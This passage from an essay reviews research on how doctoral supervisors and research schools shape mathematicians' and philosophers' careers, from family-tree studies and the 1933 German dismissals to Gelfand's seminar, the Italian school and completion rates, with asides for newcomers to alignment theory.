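To illustrate these percentages with an invented figure, suppose the shuffled trees gave an expected total of 400 students for every 100 people. Then 100 early students of prolific supervisors would have 516 students, 100 late students of such supervisors would have 276, and 100 people whose supervisors had only one or two students would have 548. These are averages, and fecundity varies so much that they are little help in predicting how many students any one person will have.

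### Why early students might have more students

Malmgren and colleagues found that people whose supervisors had few students tended to have relatively many themselves, which suggests that students don't simply copy their supervisors. They suggested that supervisors with few students may be more aware of how much effort each one needs, and so train them better, or may choose or attract students with more talent for supervising.

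They had a similar pair of explanations for prolific supervisors. These supervisors may devote less and less to each student as their careers go on, or students who hope to supervise many people may seek them out early, while less ambitious students come later. The shuffled trees can't show whether teaching or selection is responsible, because shuffling breaks the link between supervisor and student whatever created it. The selection explanation also requires ambitious students to be good at spotting early signs of promise, since nobody knows in advance that a young supervisor will end up with ten or more students.

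Other studies disagree about whether students do worse when their supervisor is busy. Ma and colleagues, who studied four sciences including mathematics, found that students were less successful if their supervisor had many other students, or if they came late in the supervisor's career. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) found no such effect among economists at eight leading American universities.

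Fecundity is also a poor measure of how good someone's research is. Malmgren and colleagues showed that members of the US National Academy of Sciences had far more students than other mathematicians, and that people who published more tended to supervise more. But as Wuestman and colleagues point out, some skilled scientists don't want to supervise, others leave for industry, and some work at universities with few doctoral students. Fecundity counts the opportunities someone had to pass on their judgment, whether or not that judgment was good. A mathematician who proves a great theorem at a college with no doctoral program therefore has a lower fecundity than someone who supervises twenty weak theses.

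### Age and number of supervisors in newer studies

Students of younger supervisors also do better in recent American data. Hong, Liu and Ni (2026), in *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes*, matched 250,838 people who earned doctorates between 2006 and 2019 with their supervisors. They called supervisors early-career if they were within ten years of their own doctorate, and late-career if they were more than twenty years past it. They adjusted for factors including the university's rank and what the student had published before starting.

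In every field, students of early-career supervisors published more than students of late-career supervisors. In mathematics and computing, they also had about 16% better odds of getting a faculty post at an American university within five years. This gap was no longer statistically significant once Hong and colleagues controlled for what students had published during the doctorate. Early-career supervisors may therefore help students get jobs mainly by getting them to publish, which is different from teaching them to choose good problems.

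Late-career supervisors seem to offer better connections. In mathematics and computing, their students had 24% higher odds of later working with one of the supervisor's collaborators without the supervisor. Hong and colleagues suggest that late-career supervisors also pass on research taste, partly because their students tended to score higher on a measure that uses citations to estimate whether a paper disrupts earlier work or develops it. The students scored higher in engineering, the natural sciences and the social sciences, but the researchers report no such advantage in mathematics and computing.

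The advantage of young supervisors may not hold everywhere. Liénard and colleagues studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had trained under one scientist as doctoral students and another as postdocs. The doctoral supervisor's age made no detectable difference to whether they stayed in research, and older postdoctoral supervisors were slightly better for them. Liénard and colleagues suggest that good mentoring may depend on the job market that students face. The mathematicians in the shuffled family trees had all graduated by 1960, while most of the life scientists finished training after 1990.

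Having more than one supervisor is also associated with later success. Wuestman and colleagues analyzed 95,502 people in the Mathematics Genealogy Project who earned doctorates after 1945 and before 2000. Each additional supervisor was associated with about 28% lower odds of never supervising anyone and, among people in a position to supervise, about 29% more expected students. This may be because the best students attract more supervisors. Wuestman and colleagues think this bias is small because they adjusted for how many students the supervisors had, but that number is a poor measure of a particular student's ability.

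Students whose two supervisors came from distant parts of the academic family tree were somewhat more likely to supervise nobody, but those who did become supervisors tended to have more students. Wuestman and colleagues see this as a gamble, because combining unrelated kinds of expertise often fails but sometimes produces something original. An alignment theorist with one mentor from mathematics and another from philosophy may be taking a similar gamble.

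### The expulsion of professors from German mathematics departments

The strongest evidence that training affects mathematicians' careers comes from the Nazi purge of German universities. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors. In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to estimate how much a department's quality affects its doctoral students.

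The government chose its victims for their ancestry or politics, so the dismissals changed the quality of departments for reasons unrelated to the students' talent. In a family tree, by contrast, supervisors and students have chosen each other.

Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and the University of Berlin lost 5 of 13, but 15 of the 33 departments lost none. Universities filled the vacancies slowly, partly because the states did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary. Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country, so they could hardly keep supervising unofficially.

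Waldinger measured each professor's quality by the papers they published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932. He counted the citations these papers received over the following fifty years and divided the total by the eight years of publication. A department's quality was the average for its professors. If three professors have scores of 1, 2 and 3, the average of 2 falls to 1.5 if the strongest leaves and rises to 2.5 if the weakest leaves. Average quality rose in ten departments after the dismissals, which helps to separate the effect of losing good mathematicians from the general upheaval of losing colleagues.

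Waldinger had records of 690 students, everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. In essence, he compared how students' results changed in departments that the dismissals had damaged with how they changed elsewhere. To use invented figures, suppose the share of students who published their thesis in a top journal fell from 35% to 20% in the damaged departments and from 20% to 17% in the others. Conditions across Germany could explain a fall of 3 percentage points, which leaves 12 that the dismissals may have caused. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Waldinger reports that their trends were similar before 1933.

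He estimated what happens when the quality of a department's faculty rises by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ:

| Outcome for the student | Average for all 690 students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
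| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large. About 24 of every 100 students published their thesis in a top journal, and better faculty would have added another 13. The citation result is especially informative because Waldinger counted citations to papers from the first thirty years after the doctorate, when a supervisor's direct help would normally have ended.

However, Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, not individual supervisors. A student at Göttingen after 1933 had lost lecturers, seminar speakers and people to talk to, even if their supervisor was still there. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals did the most harm to students of highly cited professors, which suggests that supervisors accounted for part of the effect. But these students also had to find someone else to guide their work, which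 could set any student back.

The results also don't show what the better departments gave their students. It could have been judgment, technical knowledge, ambitious classmates or a recommendation from someone famous. German students often changed universities. If the strongest of them avoided the damaged departments after 1933, part of the apparent effect would be due to selection.

Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of a department's faculty didn't affect its professors' productivity, though having good co-authors did. Professors can rely on colleagues elsewhere, but most doctoral students don't yet know anyone outside their own university. A newcomer to alignment theory is in much the same position, so the people around a mentor may matter as much as the mentor.

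### Economics students and their supervisors

Angrist and Diederichs found much less evidence of an effect among American economists. Their main analysis covers people who finished doctorates at eight universities between 1994 and 2017, and counts what each person published in 137 influential journals in the six years after graduating.

In comparisons of individual students, the supervisor seems to matter a great deal. The best predictor of a student's success was the success of the supervisor's earlier students. When those students had published one more paper each on average, the new student published 0.43 more, an increase of about 25%. The supervisors' own research was a weaker predictor. When the supervisors had published one more paper over the previous five years, the student published 0.12 more, or about 7%.

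Angrist and Diederichs then looked at whole universities. If successful supervisors make their students better, a university's graduates should publish more in years when it employs more such supervisors. If these supervisors only attract the department's best students, hiring another one changes who works with whom but not how much the graduates publish overall. In this comparison, the evidence for an effect was much weaker, and it was strongest for the supervisors' own research. So a supervisor's record with earlier students, which is the best predictor of a student's success, may largely reflect which students choose that supervisor.

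This is consistent with Waldinger's result. Göttingen lost more than half its professors within two years, while American economics departments usually change gradually, and the effects of small changes are harder to detect. Weak evidence of an effect also doesn't show that there is no effect. In both studies, the quality of the faculty's research is the best-supported influence on students. A newcomer choosing a mentor should probably give more weight to the mentor's research than to a list of successful former students.

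### Students of future prizewinners

Ma and colleagues tried to control for selection by comparing supervisors who looked the same when students chose them. They used records of 37,157 supervisors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They grouped supervisors in sixes matched on eleven characteristics, including field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. One supervisor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students could not have known who would win, so all six should have attracted students of similar ability.

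Students of future prizewinners and students of supervisors who never won a prize looked similar at first. They got jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference. For about ten years, students of the supervisors who never won were ahead, averaging 37 citations a year compared with 28. After that, the future prizewinners' students overtook them.

Before adjustment, students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as students of closely matched supervisors. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the student's citations and co-authors, these students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy of Sciences. The drop from 5.2 to 2.1 shows how misleading a simple comparison can be, even when the supervisors are closely matched.

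Ma and colleagues think future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose problems and frame questions. Roberta Sinatra of the IT University of Copenhagen praised the study's controls and told Chemistry World that "there is a hidden know-how that passes from mentor to protégé". That is plausible, but the study did not measure what students learned. Able students may instead have chosen these supervisors for promising ideas that citations didn't yet reflect. Prizes are also an awkward measure of success, because they increasingly go to a small network of elite scientists and their students, according to *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. A prizewinner's student may therefore win prizes because of better research judgment, or just because of better connections to the people who award them.

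Students did better if they worked on different topics from their supervisors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that supervisors teach skills that students can apply to new subjects. But independence may also be a sign of ability, since a weak student may stay with the supervisor's topic because they can't find another. The analysis combined all four fields, and the finding about joint papers is probably less informative about mathematics, where supervisors seldom publish thesis work with their students.

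Other studies found advantages in staying close to a supervisor's work. Angrist and Diederichs report that economics students did better when their research was closer to their supervisors'. Liénard and colleagues compared the wording of scientists' abstracts and found that people were more likely to stay in research if their two supervisors did different work and their own early papers resembled both. These results fit together if students benefit from learning a supervisor's subject thoroughly and then moving away from it, which would support Atiyah's advice to branch out soon after the thesis. However, no one has tested this by following the same mathematicians through both stages, and a mentor who meets someone for only a few months would see very little of the second stage.

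### What exists for philosophy

There are no comparable studies of philosophers. Hong and colleagues left out the humanities because much of the research appears in books, which their data on papers would miss. The Academic Family Tree, an online genealogy that Liénard and colleagues used for life scientists, had about 700,000 entries in 61 fields, including philosophy, by 2018. Someone could shuffle the philosophers' family tree as Malmgren and colleagues shuffled the mathematicians', but the results would be less reliable because the project relies on its users to report mistakes and covers some fields much better than others.

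Figures on where philosophy graduates find jobs mostly cover departments rather than individual supervisors. A department's record depends on the students it admits, its reputation with employers and the work of all its supervisors, so a student can't use it to choose between two supervisors in the same department. Researchers could learn more by comparing a department's graduates before and after a prominent supervisor retired or moved. They would still have to allow for the fact that the supervisor's name on a letter of recommendation could help a student get a job without improving the student's arguments. For now, most of what we know about individual philosophy supervisors comes from recollections like Dennett's of Ryle.

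## What happens when one teacher dominates a research school?

Ryle influenced Dennett through private meetings, and Dennett remained free to ignore him. It is harder to disagree with a teacher who also runs the weekly seminar, edits a journal and finds people jobs. Several famous teachers in mathematics and philosophy had some of this power over their students and colleagues. Their students gained a great deal from it but had fewer chances to find out when the teacher was wrong.

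### The parts of a research school

*Research Schools and Their Histories* (Servos, 1993) quotes historians' standard definition of a research school, by Gerald Geison. It is a small group of established scientists who pursue "a reasonably coherent programme of research" with their advanced students, at one institution and in constant contact. The historian J. B. Morrell studied the chemist Justus Liebig's nineteenth-century laboratory and concluded that a school needs patrons, a regular intake of students, a leader who can pick profitable directions, a reliable way to reach readers, and a supply of problems that students can solve in a limited time by predictable methods.

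In mathematics and philosophy, a seminar usually takes the place of a shared laboratory. Members learn which problems matter from the topics the leader chooses, and they learn the group's standards from the answers the leader accepts. The leader may also control a journal and recommend people for jobs. A student can then depend on one person for a research problem, an audience, a publication and a salary, which is convenient but causes difficulty if the two disagree.

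Scientists had doubts about schools long before historians studied them. August Kekulé, a chemist who started as Liebig's pupil and then learned from three others, was pleased that he "no longer belonged to any school". In 1972 Diana Crane reserved the word "school" for groups that accept a leader's ideas uncritically and can start their own journal to get around outside referees. Later historians viewed schools more favorably, because tightly run ones have regularly produced highly original scientists. Servos suspects that technique was a small part of what these scientists were taught, and that they mainly learned how the problems of their field fit together and found the enthusiasm to keep going.

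In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins traced chains of teachers and pupils through the history of philosophy. He found that only about three to six schools at a time reproduce themselves for more than a generation or two, and called this the "law of small numbers". An argument needs at least two sides, and two opposed sides tend to attract a third that mediates between them. But people can follow only a few positions at once, so when there are too many, some fail to recruit students and die out. In a passage that appears in *On the acrimoniousness of intellectual disputes* (2020), Collins says that when a single position dominates, the result is stagnation under an old orthodoxy that has stopped being creative. His law concerns which ideas attract followers, and a school can recruit well whether or not its ideas are true.

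### Luzin's students in Moscow

Nikolai Luzin began to gather young mathematicians around him in Moscow in 1914. The group, nicknamed "Lusitania", worked on functions of a real variable and on complicated sets of points. *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia* (Kutateladze, 2007) lists four of Luzin's students who became full members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, including Andrei Kolmogorov, and five who became corresponding members.

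*Luzin and the Soviets* describes how one of the first students, Mikhail Suslin, was working in Luzin's seminar in 1916 when he found a counterexample to a claim by the famous mathematician Henri Lebesgue. Lebesgue had claimed in 1905 that if you project a Borel set in the plane onto a line, the result is also a Borel set. Borel sets are the sets you can build from simple ones, such as rectangles, by repeatedly combining them, taking their overlap and taking what lies outside them.

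The shadow of what several sets have in common can differ from what their shadows have in common. This is easy to miss because the shadow of two sets together is just their two shadows together. For a counterexample, let the first set contain the points (0, *y*) with 0 < *y* < 1, the second those with 0 < *y* < 1/2, the third those with 0 < *y* < 1/3, and so on. Every set has the same shadow on the horizontal axis, the single point 0, but no point belongs to all of the sets, so what they have in common has no shadow. Suslin and Luzin went on to study the larger class of sets that such shadows form, now called analytic sets.

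Suslin was a student with no reputation when he overturned a claim by one of the leading analysts in Europe, but anyone who could follow his counterexample had to accept it. Luzin's seminar gave him the problem and a teacher who saw how to build on the answer. Suslin published only one paper before he died of typhus in 1919.

In July 1936 the newspaper *Pravda* attacked Luzin as an enemy of the Soviet state, and there was an attempt to expel him from the Academy (MacTutor, *The 1936 Luzin affair*). Some of his former students joined in, accusing him of taking Suslin's results for himself and even hinting, absurdly, that he had contributed to Suslin's death. Teachers and students who develop an idea together can easily disagree about credit, but a political campaign was a bad way to settle the matter, so the affair is poor evidence of how Luzin treated dissent. Luzin survived, and his students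 carried the mathematics into many other fields.

### Gelfand's Monday evenings

Israel Gelfand ran the best-known of the later Moscow seminars from 1943 to 1989. Kolmogorov had admitted him to graduate study without a high school diploma. *Creative Discomfort* (Gerovitch, 2016) describes the seminar using attendees' memories. Gelfand often arrived an hour or two late, and the audience discussed mathematics in the corridor while they waited. The seminar then ran until a cleaner came to claim the room. Anyone who got past the university's guards could attend, including high school students and Jewish mathematicians to whom Soviet institutions had denied places or jobs.

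Gelfand constantly interrupted speakers at his seminar. One speaker timed a two-hour session and found that he himself had spoken for only ten minutes. Another time, Gelfand told a speaker that his approach was completely wrong and asked a high school student to give the talk properly the following week. Gelfand also appointed a "designated listener", usually someone young, to say whether the talk made sense. In *The Designated Listener*, Khovanova remembers doing this for four years. Gelfand called her a fool if she said she didn't understand. If she said she did, he sent her to the blackboard, where he usually found a fault in her explanation and called her a fool anyway. She still admired the seminar, because at most others she was sure that nobody understood anything.

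Participants in Gelfand's seminar learned to look for the simplest example that captures a phenomenon and not to believe a claim just because of who had made it. Unlike Moore, who kept his topology students away from other subjects, Gelfand exposed beginners to nearly every field at once. But as Gerovitch points out, everyone except Gelfand could be interrogated. One speaker ended up in tears after hours of questioning, and other people stopped coming.

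Gelfand also had practical power. He found people jobs, edited a journal from 1967 and wrote nearly all of his 445 papers and books with co-authors. He often used this power generously, for instance by publishing mathematicians whom other journals discriminated against. But Gerovitch concludes that Gelfand's students too often came to depend on him for jobs and ideas. Some outgrew this dependence and became outstanding mathematicians, and others never did.

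Students in Moscow could work with mathematicians other than Gelfand. Yuri Manin gave his students a lot of freedom and assigned them no problems, while Vladimir Arnold posed a new set each year and kept tighter control. Beilinson (2015), in *I.M. Gelfand and His Seminar*, recalls that when he proved a theorem close to one of Gelfand's, Gelfand ordered him to leave Manin and become his own student. Beilinson refused, and their relationship was excellent from then on. Gelfand later rescued Beilinson when the new head of his laboratory wanted to get rid of him. Beilinson was exceptionally talented and already had a supervisor, and a student without those advantages might have found it harder to refuse.

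The seminar declined after Gelfand moved to the United States in 1989. Mikhail Shubin, a regular participant, had taken notes for 25 years, and they are now online as the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Notes of the talks at the I.M.Gelfand Seminar*. Such notes can preserve the mathematics better than the questioning, which is what most participants remembered.

### What isolation did to Soviet mathematics

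One of the charges against Luzin was that he saved his best results for foreign journals. After 1936 Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. The authorities opened letters from abroad and restricted travel, so for decades Soviet mathematics worked somewhat like one very large research school. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the economists Borjas and Doran measured how this isolation affected what people studied and what happened when it ended.

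In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published about one paper for every three American ones, but the ratio varied by field. For every American paper there were 1.4 Soviet papers in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute much of this variation to where influential teachers happened to work. Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that attracted Arnold as a teenager, and the fields they developed stayed popular there for decades. John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard did the same for the topology of manifolds in the United States. There were other causes too. Computer science needed equipment that Soviet universities lacked, and statistics was politically dangerous because it could involve sensitive data.

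After 1992 more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran used their arrival as a natural experiment. For each of 29,392 American mathematicians, they calculated the correlation between how the person's pre-1990 papers were spread across 63 fields and how Soviet papers were. They then compared each person's output before and after 1992, allowing for experience and for general changes from year to year. Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with this competition in mind.

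Americans whose work most resembled Soviet work became less productive. Those whose work had a correlation of 1 with Soviet work lost about 0.13 papers a year relative to those with a correlation of 0. That adds up to 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, when the average American mathematician published only 6.8. Borjas and Doran think the main reason was competition for a nearly fixed number of jobs and a limited amount of attention, so the loss is weak evidence about the quality of either country's mathematics.

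American doctoral students with a Soviet émigré as supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, and the gap was about as large between students at the same university. Good teaching could explain the gap, but the émigrés were among the best Soviet mathematicians, and strong students may have sought them out. Students whose American supervisors worked in Soviet-style fields did worse after 1992, when the specialties they had learned suddenly had more experts than jobs.

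Isolation had also kept good work from people who needed it. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Then he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. After 1990 the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse gained readers. The two communities' interests had diverged, but Americans could use a Soviet theorem as soon as they read it, without adopting the outlook of the school that had produced it.

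### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Algebraic geometers study the curves, surfaces and other shapes that polynomial equations define. In the decades around 1900, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques led an Italian school that classified algebraic surfaces, a major achievement of the period. They relied heavily on geometric intuition, and at first they were careful to admit it. *Guido Castelnuovo and his heritage* quotes a paper in which Castelnuovo concedes that one step rests more on intuition and several checks than on a complete argument. This is the kind of labelling that Jaffe and Quinn recommend. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) explains that the school's leaders did not see intuition as the opposite of rigor.

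According to the Wikipedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, standards were high under Castelnuovo, looser under Enriques and worse from about 1930 under Francesco Severi. Enriques's colleagues accepted arguments from the "principle of continuity", which held that "what is true up to the limit is true at the limit". Suppose you slide a straight line across a circle until it just touches the edge. The line meets the circle at two points until the limit, where it meets the circle at one. A geometer can preserve the principle by counting the point of contact twice. This is often right, but the principle was never stated precisely enough to settle when.

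From 1921 to 1949, Enriques and Severi argued in print about supposed proofs of a theorem. Roughly, it states that if a suitable curve on a surface can move in some direction to a first approximation, then it belongs to a family of curves that actually moves that way. Henri Poincaré had proved this in 1910 with methods from analysis, but the Italians wanted an algebraic proof. Severi had begun his career as Enriques's assistant, and neither man could convince the other. Enriques died in 1946 with the matter unsettled. The American mathematician David Mumford, who called the dispute "endless and depressing", wrote that nobody had an algebraic proof until 1960.

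Disputes over proofs do not usually last this long. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) contrasts this one with the case of Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 published a proof that four colors are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed to arrangements of countries that Kempe had failed to consider. Nobody defended the proof after that. The paper connects this to a norm proposed by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, that a proof should contain enough detail for anyone with a counterexample to the conclusion to use it to find the faulty step. If an argument relies on trained intuition, there may be no such step to find.

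Severi had a great deal of power. Guerraggio, in *Francesco Severi and the Fascist Regime*, describes how he went over to Mussolini's side in the 1920s, stayed close to him and escaped the postwar purge of the universities almost unscathed. Severi also founded Italy's national institute for advanced mathematics. The lack of a shared way to check arguments probably contributed more to the school's decline than fear of contradicting him did. Younger mathematicians may well have kept quiet, but Enriques was famous, senior and willing to object, and his objections did not settle anything.

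Much of the school's work survived because others rebuilt it. André Weil and Oscar Zariski put algebraic geometry on new algebraic foundations. *Italian school of algebraic geometry* recounts that Kunihiko Kodaira reworked Enriques's classification of surfaces in the 1960s, as did Igor Shafarevich and his students, and that William Fulton and Robert MacPherson reworked other Italian methods in the 1970s. Many of Enriques's claims turned out to be correct. His intuition was excellent, but younger members of the school may have found it easier to copy his habit of skipping steps than to acquire the judgment that made it fairly safe. Polanyi's apprentice, who absorbs good and bad habits without telling them apart, would have the same difficulty.

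### Wittgenstein's classes at Cambridge

Ludwig Wittgenstein taught at Cambridge in the 1930s and 1940s. His student Norman Malcolm, in a memoir excerpted in Philosophy Now, calls him "a frightening person at these classes", impatient and quick to anger. But Wittgenstein insisted fiercely on hearing any objection. He was as hard on himself, and often felt so disgusted with what he had said that he rushed off to the cinema as soon as the class ended. Unlike most lecturers, he let his students watch him think.

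Wittgenstein did little to build a school on purpose. He had only one official doctoral student, Alice Ambrose, who was at Cambridge from 1932 to 1938. Loner, on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, describes how she had to balance deference with originality, as Cambridge often expected of women. Wittgenstein also advised his followers to give up philosophy, and UnHerd reports that one of the brightest did. Not all his students were submissive by nature. According to Erbacher, Rush Rhees, who began attending the lectures in 1933, had been thrown out of an ethics course in America for refusing to accept the professor's doctrines.

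A school still formed around Wittgenstein. He published very little in these years, so most outsiders learned his new ideas from people who had heard him in person. Rhees and two others became his literary executors. His main later work, *Philosophical Investigations*, came out in 1953, two years after his death. About ten years after Wittgenstein died, Gasking wrote in *Wittgenstein's Influence* that philosophy in Britain and the Commonwealth had changed so much, chiefly because of him, that some people spoke of a revolution. His influence in America was much smaller. This difference suggests that his ideas did not spread through good arguments alone, though American philosophers also had strong traditions of their own.

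An outsider who wanted to test Wittgenstein's ideas first had to establish what they were. The Wikipedia article *Ludwig Wittgenstein* quotes his friend Georg Henrik von Wright, who recalled that Wittgenstein thought even his professed disciples generally misunderstood him. If they did, a critic who had learned his views from a disciple could hardly know whether an objection applied to what Wittgenstein actually thought. Suslin did not have this problem with Lebesgue, whose false claim was in print and had only one meaning.

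### Popper's seminar at the London School of Economics

Karl Popper ought to have been the ideal leader of a school, because he thought knowledge grows through criticism. *Summary of Popper's lectures at the LSE* describes his four steps of inquiry: starting from a problem, proposing tentative solutions, eliminating errors by criticism and testing, and ending with new problems.

His lectures partly lived up to this. A former student recalls in *Memories of Popper & the LSE* (2010) that there was no reading list, and that when asked about the examination, Popper said he did not believe in examinations. He welcomed interruptions, and lectures often turned into discussions between him and a handful of others. The student found this fascinating and kept coming for about five years. The student's tutor was Joseph Agassi, who had been Popper's research assistant before becoming a colleague. At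 their first meeting Agassi asked the student what he had to say for himself, and when the student hesitated, told him to come back when he had something. *A London memory* (2011) gives another listener's less democratic impression, of Popper sitting as if on a throne, with a disciple on either side like a guard.

Popper also ran a research seminar that even undergraduates could apply to join. A former student writes in ideje.hr's *Diversity in the university* (2021) that members of the department criticized visiting speakers there, often without restraint. He also took a wide range of philosophy courses, all taught from a distinctive perspective that Popper had influenced. He had learned to criticize, but only later did he fully appreciate how particular that perspective was. These are the memories of three people who chose to be there, so they can't show how students who disagreed with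 Popper got on.

Popper's best-known critics included Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos, who taught in Popper's own department. More than half a century after the seminar's heyday, Agassi (2022), in *Popper and His Popular Critics*, conceded that some of their criticism was valid but considered it marginal. He may be right, but there is no agreed way to tell a marginal criticism from a fatal one, and the people best placed to decide had often trained in the school. Even Popper's British Academy memoir is by a member of the school, John Watkins, who succeeded him at the London School of Economics.

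### How long can a mistake last?

Beilinson remarks that "in mathematics, unlike elsewhere, wrong notions die off easily". Lebesgue's false claim and Kempe's faulty proof each lasted eleven years, until Suslin corrected the first and Heawood the second. Each needed only a counterexample that others could check. They didn't need anyone's permission, and once the counterexamples were available, it didn't matter who had taught whom.

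A philosophical framework seldom fails in this way. Its supporters can answer an objection by revising a minor claim, rejecting a premise or explaining that the critic has misunderstood, and some of these replies will be good. But if the supporters also choose the next lecturers, examine the theses and referee the papers, a mistaken framework can last for as long as they keep hiring one another. It may then disappear because a rival school recruits better, as Collins's account would suggest, and not because anyone has refuted it. Agassi calls Popper's older critics, who argued in Wittgenstein's style, "now defunct", but that doesn't mean they were wrong. The success or decline of their schools is poor evidence of whether Wittgenstein or Popper was mistaken.

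The Italian case shows that proofs can be just as hard to correct as philosophical frameworks if a reader has to share the school's intuition before judging them. Enriques and Severi failed for 28 years to settle whether particular proofs worked. Outside checking protects mathematicians, and the Italian school lost much of that protection when it stopped writing arguments that strangers could check.

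The mathematical mistakes were still easier to settle than the philosophical ones. Weil, Zariski and their successors could restate the Italian results in precise terms and find out which were true. With a proof assistant like Lean, Enriques and Severi would have had to fill the gap or admit that they couldn't. Nobody has found a similar test for Wittgenstein's view of language or Popper's view of science, since supporters and critics would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

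Alignment theory contains both kinds of claim. If a respected theorist publishes a false theorem about shutdown, any competent newcomer can expose it, as Suslin did. If the theorist's definition of safe shutdown is wrong, students who learned the subject through it may defend it for years, and in a small field they may soon choose the next students. Kekulé avoided this problem by moving from teacher to teacher. The finding that students do better when they leave their supervisor's topics also suggests that it helps not to depend on one teacher. Beilinson stayed in one city, but he could turn Gelfand down because Manin's seminar also met there.

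## How many doctoral students finish, and how long do they take?

Most memories of Gelfand's and Popper's seminars, and most accounts of doctoral training, come from people who stayed. Anyone judging how well doctorates in pure mathematics and philosophy train students also has to count those who left.

### What the figures measure

The completion rate is the share of an entering group that earns the degree within a stated time. Attrition is the share that leaves without the degree. The two don't add up to 100% while some students are still enrolled.

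Time to degree is usually the median among graduates, so it leaves out everyone who quit. The annual U.S. Survey of Earned Doctorates, for example, collects information only on people who received a research doctorate, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*.

Suppose 20 students start together. Ten leave, and the other ten finish after 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9 years. The median time to degree among those who finish is six years, but only six of the 20 have a doctorate six years after starting. If the four slowest finishers had also left, the median would improve to five years, but the completion rate would fall from 50% to 30%.

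Completion rates also depend on when the counting stops. The National Research Council's *The Path to the Ph.D.* (1996) reprints an example by William Bowen and Neil Rudenstine, in which 100 students start a doctorate in 1972. After six years, 50 have finished, 25 have left and 25 are still enrolled. After ten years, 60 have finished, 32 have left and 8 are still enrolled.

Completion rates depend just as much on when the counting starts. Some universities count people as doctoral students only once they become candidates, usually with little left to do except the thesis. Bowen and Rudenstine had records from ten American universities for students in six fields, including mathematics, who entered between 1972 and 1976. Of these, 87% reached the second year, about 80% of those completed everything but the thesis, and 81% of that group earned the doctorate. Together, these figures give a completion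 rate of about 56%. A university that counted only students who had reached the thesis stage could report 81% from the same records.

### Mathematics and philosophy side by side

The best completion figure for mathematics comes from the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of American universities. Sowell (2008), in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition*, presented its results for 12,135 students who started doctorates between 1992 and 1995. Ten years after starting, 51% of the mathematics students had the degree, compared with 59% in physics and 62% in chemistry. The rate for the humanities was 49%, with no separate figure for philosophy. These students started more than thirty years ago, so the figures may not describe today's students.

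A few years later, the National Research Council collected completion rates for individual programs, counting humanities students who finished within eight years and all others who finished within six. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Attrition in Humanities Doctorate Programs* reports that the middle half of programs graduated between about 25% and 55% of their students within those limits, both in the humanities and in the mathematical and physical sciences. Humanities graduates of that period took a median of about ten years, so the eight-year limit excluded many students who finished later.

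Newer figures for philosophy come from *Doctoral Program Attrition*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA) for which Martin Willard and Carolyn Dicey Jennings gathered records that universities had published. Of the 97 students who started in 2006 in one group of 15 to 20 programs at public universities, 56% had finished after ten years, 36% had left and 8% were still enrolled. At the eight philosophy programs of the University of California, 49% of those who started between 2006 and 2009 finished within eight years, and 62% within ten.

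The newest figures on time to degree are from the 2024 Survey of Earned Doctorates. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports them in two tables, *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex* and *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*. The second table combines philosophy with religious studies.

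| American students | Measure | Mathematics | Philosophy, or nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered 1992–95 (Sowell) | Finished within ten years | 51% | 49% (all humanities) |
| Entered from 1996 to about 2000 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences) | Finished within six years (sciences) or eight (humanities), middle half of programs | About 25–55% (with physical sciences) | About 25–55% (all humanities) |
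| Entered 2006, public universities (Blog of the APA) | Finished within ten years | No figure | 56% |
| Entered 2006–09, University of California (Blog of the APA) | Finished within ten years | No figure | 62% |
| Graduated 2024 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) | Median years from starting the doctoral program | 5.8 | 7.0 (with religious studies) |
| Graduated 2024 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics) | Median years from starting any graduate study | 6.0 | 9.8 (with religious studies) |

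On these figures, between half and two-thirds of students in each field finish within ten years. The philosophy figures are for students who started more than a decade later, at fewer universities, so they don't show that philosophers now finish at a higher rate than mathematicians.

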